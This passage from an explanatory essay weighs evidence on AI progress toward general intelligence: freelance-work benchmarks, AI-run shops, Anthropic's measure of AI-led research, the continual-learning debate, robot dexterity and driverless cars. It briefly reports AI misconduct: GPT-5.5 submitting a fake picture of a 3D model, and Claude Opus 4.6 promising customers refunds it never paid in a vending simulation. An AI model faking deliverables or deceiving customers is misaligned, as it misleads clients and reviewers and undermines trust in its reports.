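| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | Between October 2025 and July 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but the best agent still failed on five projects out of six. The July figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the newer versions of Fable, so the current top score is probably higher.

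Part of the rise came from the test setup. In July a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the client's description and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, because Fable costs more to run. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects. If it had failed all the rest, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

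The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. The AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and examining its shape. This supports the skeptics' explanation of why AI succeeded at mathematics first. Lean rejects faulty proofs, but judging a design takes many of the same skills as making it, so an agent that lacks them may not notice that its own work is bad.

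Models do better on work from a single office. The research group Epoch AI tested them on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The score is the share of the marking scheme they satisfied, not the share of tasks they completed well enough to use. In an earlier attempt, an Epoch researcher found that AI failed every task he took from his own job. Partial marks show progress sooner than the Remote Labor Index does, but a client who needs a usable video gets little value from an incomplete one.

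### Running a shop

Running a shop tests whether a model can keep making sound decisions over weeks. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

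The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's account that June of the experiment, Project Vend. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced an end to discounts, but was offering them again within days.

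Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models, better records of stock and customers, and stricter procedures, and by December 2025 the business had largely stopped losing money. But when reporters at The Wall Street Journal got a similar machine that month, they persuaded it to give away its goods, including a games console, and it ended up about $1,000 in the red. A model that runs a shop well for cooperative customers may do badly once people try to exploit it, much as KataGo played superhuman Go until an opponent searched for its weaknesses.

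Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, which would soon cause trouble for a real shop. These results are old by the standards of 2026. Companies can also train models on a simulated business, so later scores would be weaker evidence of how a model copes with real customers.

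### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of its research

AI has advanced much faster at Anthropic's own research, which is also paid work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

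IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading", the level just below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated with staff in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

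An obvious weakness of the estimate is that Claude judged its own contribution, and AI reviewers greatly overrated AI's work in the freelance test. Rating who led a task may be easier than rating a 3D model, but nobody outside Anthropic has shown that it is. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives as a reason to treat the company's figures with care. A constant bias could inflate the 26%, but would not by itself explain such a steep rise since February. METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress, which followed three months inside the company, also suggests that the rise is real.

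### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that such capable models make poor employees because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast by tidying up transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors also had faults at first, but they noticed what worked and got better, whereas the models made no lasting progress.

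An LLM's network stays fixed while people work with it, so they teach it through notes. On the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away after one mistake and left notes about it for the next student, who had never touched a saxophone. No set of notes, however long, would produce a good player. A model can pick up someone's preferences during a session, and Patel found that its suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

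Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies were getting around the problem by training models in one skill after another, like browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close. An industry now supplies the practice material. According to invertedpassion, an expert in a specialised task, such as buying a foreign company with borrowed money, designs an imitation workplace with files, spreadsheets and a marking scheme. AI companies buy thousands of these and train their models in them.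 A model trained this way may do many jobs well without having learned any of them from its employer.

### Replies to the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning more closely than Patel allowed. People notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same. Greenblatt thought that models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also thought a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, although nobody had made such training easy for users.

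Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expected longer contexts and more computing power to make systems that look "indistinguishable from continual learning". A context is the text a model can take into account at one time. If it holds a year of correspondence, the model may never need to change its network to remember a client's preferences. GPT-6 Astra's use of notes in the ARC-AGI-3 games partly supports this. But a game lasts minutes and its rules fit into a few lines, whereas much of what a good editor knows is hard to put into words.

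Researchers are also trying to change the network itself without damaging it. The same adjustable values serve many skills, so an adjustment that teaches a model something new can spoil what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary training on the same facts.

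*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions later without seeing the passage. It answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. After many updates, though, it began to forget earlier passages. Both experiments used small models and mainly tested recall of facts. Neither tested whether a model gets better at a job over several months, which is what Patel was asking for.

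### Why Patel changed his forecast

In November 2026 Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year he had said it was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast without concluding that models could now learn on the job. Later in November he still described GPT-6 as "narrow intelligence" that could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor.

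Patel changed his mind about how much this matters. He had watched models go from failing at high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving some of the hardest open problems two years later, and he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics they are best at. Much progress in AI has come from combining known ideas and trying them out, without much new theory. He gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. A friend who works in AI argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. AI research also has checkable goals, such as accurately predicting text the model has not seen. Patel reasons that if AI becomes very good at AI research, it can find the missing learning methods, and the improved systems will be good at everything else.

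Besides METR's finding and Anthropic's 26%, he cites OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. The heaviest tenth of AI users among them used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 by the end of August. This spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a model will otherwise learn to raise its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. Patel answered that several measures of general ability are hard to cheat, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data contributed more than better network designs to progress in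 the first stage of training since 2019. Most of the improvement came from filtering data and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

This answers Wu better for general learning ability than for particular jobs. An AI with a better way to learn would still need information about each job, and research inside a data centre can't reveal what one podcast's audience likes or why a factory's customers keep returning a part. If the missing method is continual learning, AI would still have to spend time in those jobs, though many copies could share what each one learned.

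### Erdil's answer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this but doubts the speed. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo was over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the world, so that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years. Kokotajlo expects problems like the large amount of data that models need to "melt away" soon after AI takes over AI research.

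Nobody has yet observed what they disagree about. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while the company was also adding computing power and buying training material, so it cannot show how far software could advance without them. Although Erdil gives full automation only even odds of arriving by 2040, he is not skeptical about what models can do. He expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, by the end of 2027.

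### Which kinds of generalisation have appeared

The proofs show that models can generalise well enough to solve important open problems, and can do so by connecting ideas from different fields. A system that only retrieved answers could not have proved that VP differs from VNP. Even if these models are still narrow in some sense, they are much broader than Deep Blue, since mathematics, programming and parts of AI research cover a great deal of difficult work.

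Models generalise less well than people from work that a program can check to work that only a person can judge. In people these abilities tend to go together, so an employer would expect someone who can prove a famous conjecture to be able to learn to run a small shop. A model's skill seems to depend much more on whether a developer could supply practice and a reliable way of marking it. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The mathematical results of 2026 make this look too sweeping, but the freelance results are still consistent with it. The rise in the freelance results from 2.5% to 16.1% could come from either better generalisation or practice on more kinds of work.

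There is still no good public evidence that a model can start a job badly and become excellent at it through experience, as Patel's editors did. A convincing test, which a new employee of ordinary ability would pass, would be to leave a model in one job for six months, with no retraining by its developer, and compare its work in the first and last months.

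## Humanoid robots and the skill of the human hand

Claude chose the stock for Anthropic's office shop, but people had to put it on the shelves, just as an IBM engineer had to move Deep Blue's pieces. Skeptics draw two conclusions from this lack of physical skill. Some hold that a mind needs a body to develop, so software without one will never be truly intelligent. Others say only that AGI has to include physical work, and that robots are far from matching a plumber or a cook. Software without a body could refute the first claim if it were intelligent enough, but only a capable robot could refute the second.

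### Whether a mind needs a body

Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued in the 1960s that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. He thought people work out what matters in a situation through their bodies rather than by consulting a store of facts. They recognise a chair as something to sit on because they have bodies that bend and get tired, and a longer list of facts about chairs would not give a computer the same understanding. The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in 2020. He thinks a computer would have to grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world before it could think as people do.

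The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), recalls that in 1948 Alan Turing thought the sure way to build a thinking machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result roam the countryside. Turing concluded that this was too hard with the technology of the day. Brooks adds that nearly everyone, himself included, once expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well, but LLMs became fluent without it.

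Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts part of the argument. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, meaning a way to predict what will happen if they act, and that text alone cannot supply a good one. In 2024 he supported this with a comparison of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

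16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That was more than fifty times the text in a large model's training data. The result depends heavily on the estimated data rate of the optic nerves. LeCun later used a tenth of that rate, which makes the child's total roughly equal to the training data of a newer model. Much of what a child sees also repeats from one second to the next, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn.

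LeCun's claim is mainly about what a machine should learn from, and he does not insist that it have a physical body. He has said that a simulated world could provide the necessary experience, and the systems he favours learn mostly from video. One of them, Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then move objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

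The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that nothing without a body can be intelligent. A follower of Dreyfus can correctly reply that the models learned from text by people who had bodies, but in doing so concedes that a machine can get the benefit of a body second-hand.

A weaker version of the argument survives, which is that second-hand knowledge leaves gaps in everyday physical sense. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in a simulated home. They tested planners, models that look at the scene and decide what a household robot should do next, with an imaginary body that carried out every instruction perfectly. The best planner still completed only 57% of its plan, on average, before it missed a step.

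### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already do well at intelligence tests and board games but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals that moved badly or misjudged distances died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection refined those skills, whereas people have done mathematics for only a few thousand years. People therefore find mathematics hard, while picking up a cup seems easy because they are unaware of how much work their brains are doing.

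The San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence explains in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that people can't put manual skills into words, so programmers can't write them down as instructions. Nor does anyone post a guide to moving one's arm while scrubbing a pan, so the web contains much less about movement than about chess or algebra.

The shortage of data seems a better guide than the age of a skill to what will be hard for machines. Recognising objects by sight is also an ancient skill, but computers became good at it in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. Dexterity may be next if someone can collect the right data, but Brooks doubts that anyone is doing so.

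### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoid robots since 1992. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, so he has a financial interest in the question.

He begins with the promise that humanoid companies use to justify the human shape, which is that one machine will do any manual job without changes to the workplace. Such a machine needs hands about as good as a person's. The companies hope to achieve this through end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns the whole path from raw input to finished output. This approach had already succeeded with speech, images and text.

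Brooks replies that the input was never really raw. Before a speech system learns anything, engineers cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of each frequency band. Much of this method came from telephone companies, which had studied how much of a voice they could discard before listeners could no longer make out the words. In image recognition, engineers arrange the pixels in a grid and design the network to recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Text depends on writing, an older invention. In each case people had already found a way to record something so that others could see, hear or read it elsewhere and later, and the recordings preserved what mattered.

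There is no standard way to record touch, store it, send it or play it back to someone else. Brooks therefore thinks that companies training robots on video of people's hands, as Figure and Tesla said they were doing in 2025, have left out the most important part, which is what the hands feel.

To show how important touch is, he cites research on the hand. Its hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how large an area they cover and how quickly they stop responding to steady pressure. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

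Brooks's evidence includes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed only her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn another the right way round before lighting it. This takes her about four times as long.

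Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings directly into actions, whereas he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concludes from all this that expecting humanoids to replace manual workers within decades is "pure fantasy thinking".

The match experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but not that the task requires it. The woman had learned to light matches with full feeling and had no time to find another method. One of Brooks's readers similarly objected that a machine could learn the same task from quite different signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he did not object to other sensors, only to relying on ordinary cameras, which makes his conclusion much narrower than his title.

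Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her movements are very different from other people's and that she could not do most factory jobs. He gave the example of finding the right object in the inside pocket of a bag, where it is out of sight. Her case suggests that a person can develop a capable mind without touch, which counts against the stronger claims that intelligence depends on the body. It also supports Brooks's view that touch matters for manual work.

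### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of data by converting a large model's training data into the time a person would need to read or view it. His figure is about 100,000 years. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. Fifteen trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) are about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute, without ever sleeping, nearly 90,000 years.

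Robots need a different kind of data, which combines video with the commands that moved each motor. The main source is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the video and commands. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings. He told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this tedious work produce only eight hours of data.

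He finds the two obvious shortcuts, video and simulation, unreliable. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Simulation works well for walking and backflips but badly for handling objects, because a grip depends on tiny bends and on friction that nobody can model precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

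Goldberg half-jokingly presents the figure of 100,000 years as a forecast, but ten thousand robots working around the clock would collect that much data in ten years. The comparison also holds only if a robot has to learn everything from robot data. Physical Intelligence's models start from a network that has already learned about objects from pictures and text. In December 2025 the company taught them most of a set of new household tasks with under nine hours of recordings per task. But Goldberg suspects that physical skill is more complex than language and may need more data.

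He expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. He proposes combining learning with traditional engineering to make robots that are good enough to sell for one job, then saving the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of recordings in four years from machines that sort parcels. That is far more than the largest research collection, though it covers only parcels.

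### How a robot model turns pictures into movements

Most of the best robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's version, which has about 5 billion parameters. Four billion are in a vision-language model that had already learned to connect pictures with words, and most of the rest are in a smaller network called the action expert.

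Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. A planner breaks this into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator may add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which can show the robot where to grip the handle. The robot has no touch sensors, so the main model relies on the step, the picture, the views from up to four cameras over the last few seconds, and the current angle of every joint.

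The action expert then produces the next 50 movement commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set based on fresh images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second.

Training consists mainly of predicting what a human operator did in the same situation. Simply averaging the operators' movements would be dangerous. If half of them reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, the average would go straight into the cup. The action expert avoids this with a technique called flow matching, which begins with random movements and gradually turns them into one sensible set. In training, a computer mixes a recorded movement with random noise,

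mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded movement

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. If the noise for one joint is 10° and the recorded angle is 30°, the right answer is +20°. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and moves a fifth of the way at a time, through 14°, 18°, 22° and 26° to 30°. A different random start may lead it around the other side of the cup, but not through it.

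Physical Intelligence also trains the model on failed attempts, video of people doing chores and material from the web. Each robot recording has labels for speed, quality and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies top quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that adding unlabelled, lower-quality recordings of laundry folding could make the model worse, but that it kept improving when the recordings were labelled.

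### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with tasks like tidying up and wiping spills. Each test had three to six instructions, and the model followed far more of them than its predecessors did. Across all experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks the model was trained on and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

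The model still needed a person's help with longer new tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it managed to load the air fryer when someone talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner, which did about as well as the human coach. This training required no new recordings of movement and was closer to how people teach each other.

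Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. This suggests that recordings of people help robots more than Goldberg expected. Both sets of results come from companies testing their own products.

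An academic test produced much worse results. Pyo and colleagues asked people what they would want a household robot to do, and built 40 of the requests into their simulated home. They then trained two leading robot models on 5.7 hours of demonstrations, and neither finished any of 120 trials. The better one, π0.5, completed 38% of the steps that involved moving to the right place, 13% of the pick-ups and none of the placements.

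This test was hard partly because it used an older model than π0.7, a cheap robot and little training data, and stopped each trial once the robot had taken 20% longer than the average human-controlled demonstration. The tasks were also longer, with about ten steps each in the demonstrations, and each extra step is another chance to fail. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and cannot recover from a failure will finish a ten-step task only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish nine in ten of these tasks, it has to get about 99% of the steps right.

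*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of the field for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. The survey identified the main bottleneck as transfer to new objects and places, which most demonstrations do not test.

### Factories and warehouses

Robots do far better where their surroundings stay the same. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots handle varied goods with over 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan picks items from shelves at close to human speed and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Amazon promotes Vulcan as its first robot with a sense of touch, which fits Brooks's view that handling objects requires touch.

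Chinese factories have begun testing robots on more delicate jobs. The table gives companies' own figures, as reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and 紫牛新闻's *灵巧手进厂“打工”了* (2026).

| Job | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separating pieces of one type of fabric for sewing | 97% | Not given |
| Repeated tasks at an electronics manufacturer | 2,283 in a row over eight hours | About 12.6 seconds each |
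| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | As little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker |
| A 72-step job of loading, screwing, testing and unloading | 98% | 8.5 minutes, against about 8 for a skilled worker |

The last of these is the most relevant to Brooks, who wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. This robot used a jointed hand for up to eight hours at a time. Its makers first tried a simple gripper, but the screwdriver's recoil kept pulling the tool loose. During a live demonstration in October 2026, staff pushed the arm, shifted the base and changed the lighting, and the robot realigned itself and carried on. One production line does not prove that such hands are economical in general. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reported the same month that prices were falling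 but makers had yet to show reliable industrial work at a competitive cost.

None of these machines can take over a worker's whole job. The general manager of the company behind the fabric robot told Xinhua that humanoids do individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people. Some robots also get help from people working remotely. A customer that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reported that the newer π0.6 had raised both speed and success rates, but said the benefits included less fatigue for its remote intervention team.

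### Whether cameras can replace touch

Some of the best evidence against Brooks comes from a set of challenges devised by his colleague Benjie Holson. Holson shares many of Brooks's doubts, and Brooks's essay quotes him at length on how little robots can sense by touch. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household tasks for humanoids, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them.

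The company's robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a camera on the wrist lets a robot judge force by sight. When it presses a knife into bread, the amount the bread squashes shows how hard it is pushing. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

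However, the results were far below human standards. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and Rivière and Denain estimate that the one with the key was about five times slower than a person. Physical Intelligence did not show it opening other locks. A wrist camera also cannot see inside a dark pocket, and Holson said nobody yet knows how to manage without touch there. Cameras have replaced touch in more tasks than Brooks expected, but not in everything workers do.

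Developers are also starting to collect the touch data that Brooks said was missing. The company behind the 72-step job makes a glove that records the position of a person's hand and touch at 746 points, and it can play the recordings back on a robot. That is far fewer than 17,000, but the number will presumably rise. If such gloves work well, Brooks will have been right that robots needed this data but too pessimistic about how long it would take to supply.

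### The hand or its controller

Another reply is that robots already have good enough hands for a great deal of work but lack a brain. Damon Binder and Ajeya Cotra, who both study how AI might develop, have argued along these lines. People who have lost a hand often use a split hook, two metal fingers that open when the wearer moves a shoulder and pulls a cable. With practice they can cook, drive and tie their shoes. Skilled operators also get useful work out of crude robots by remote control.

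The tests in the simulated home support this reply. Before Pyo and colleagues trained their models, a person operating the same simulated robot completed all 40 tasks, taking about two minutes on each. The robot's body was therefore adequate, and the models failed because they controlled it badly.

Ai and colleagues asked ten of their best operators to fold a shirt with a large two-armed robot that none of them had used for folding. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The model, which had never folded anything with that robot either, succeeded in 80%. If robots lacked only good control, the operators should have done much better than the model. But these were the operators' first attempts, and they would probably have improved with practice, whereas a model with a fixed network would not. At a skill it has practised on another robot, the model seems to be about as good as a person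 new to the machine.

Hands still limit what robots can do. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot could not turn the sleeve the right way out, and it could peel an orange only with a tool. The wearer of a split hook also gets some feedback, because they can judge how hard the hook is gripping from the pull of the cable. The evidence as a whole suggests that control is the main problem for ordinary chores, and that better hands and sensors matter more for fine work or work done out of sight. If so, progress in AI could improve existing robots, although each improvement still depends on data from the physical world.

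### Changing the work to suit the robot

People can also change the task. Brooks himself says shippers switched to soft packages partly because robots with suction cups can grip them easily. A factory owner can move a shelf or redesign a part, and a robot's body need not resemble a person's. Legs are a particular liability because a walking robot that loses its balance throws its limbs about with great force. The danger grows quickly with size, since doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. He expects future "humanoids" to have wheels, and Holson prefers wheels to legs.

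Redesign helps less in homes. Many new appliances accept commands over a network, so a robot doesn't have to press their buttons. A command can start a washing machine, for example, but someone still has to put the clothes in. Such commands could complete only about 40% of the 1,443 requests that Pyo and colleagues collected.

A company that wants cheaper production can redesign its factory to suit its robots, so it will not care whether they could cope in an unaltered one. But redesign does not help with Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, because nobody can prepare that kitchen in advance.

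Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects reliability to take a long time, because a robot that folds one sock may fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He compares home robots with Waymo's driverless cars, which were on the road in 2009, although he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

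## Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Driving is the physical task on which AI has the longest public record, and for much of that time people have been promising dates by which cars would drive themselves. It is easier than housework in that the system has no hands to control and only has to steer, accelerate and brake, but harder in that a mistake can kill someone.

### From a Munich freeway to half a million rides a week

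In 1987 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon become dexterous, heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people did not see such cars as practical until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for them on mock city streets. In 2012 one of Google's driverless cars took him onto Highway 101 and safely back.

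In 2015, Google gave a blind man in Austin, Texas, its first ride on public roads with nobody else in the car. Its car project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

The industry had promised much more. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 forecasts from a 2017 collection of executives' promises. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. He does not call a car driverless if remote staff help it, so a more lenient judge might say a few came true eventually. Some of the companies gave up. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and ended the service a year later.

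eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at this rate it would probably reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 it was providing a little over half a million a week. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

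In September Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Other counts range from 13 to 15. Google and Waymo took eleven years to offer the public a driverless ride anywhere, but Waymo went from three cities to about 14 in less than two years.

### Crashes and remote help

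Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo (2026) estimates that it prevented 841 crashes with injuries. By these figures, its cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers.

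That is a large difference, but it does not cover every kind of driving. Waymo compares its cars with people on surface streets, not freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so results from earlier miles may be a poor guide to today's cars. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

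*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups of people who still help driverless cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, but they don't steer it themselves. Gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers left open.

In January Brooks wrote that robotaxis were believed to need remote help every few miles. California's figures suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops with remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. If the figure leaves out help for moving cars, the true rate is higher. Waymo also pays for this help on empty trips, and its cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

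### Why rare situations slow the last stage

In November 2025 a delivery truck stood outside Brooks's house, on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked towards it to make it back off, because he thought it had not detected the driver behind the truck. He believes any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. Drivers often meet situations as odd as this one, even if few meet this exact scene.

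Suppose a car meets an unusual situation every 100 miles. The distance it can go between failures is

miles between failures = 100 ÷ share of unusual situations it mishandles

| Unusual situations handled correctly | Miles between failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 1,000,000 |

A car that handles 99% of unusual situations has a 99.8% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without a failure. Passengers would have to take hundreds of such rides to notice that it was worse than one that handles 99.99%, so a smooth ride in 2012 was weak evidence of how much work remained.

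The failure rate does not show it either. Suppose two companies' cars both fail every 10,000 miles, and each company's test fleet drives 10 million miles a year. At the first company, all the failures are of ten kinds, each occurring every 100,000 miles. The fleet has each kind of failure about 100 times a year, so engineers might fix all ten within a year or two.

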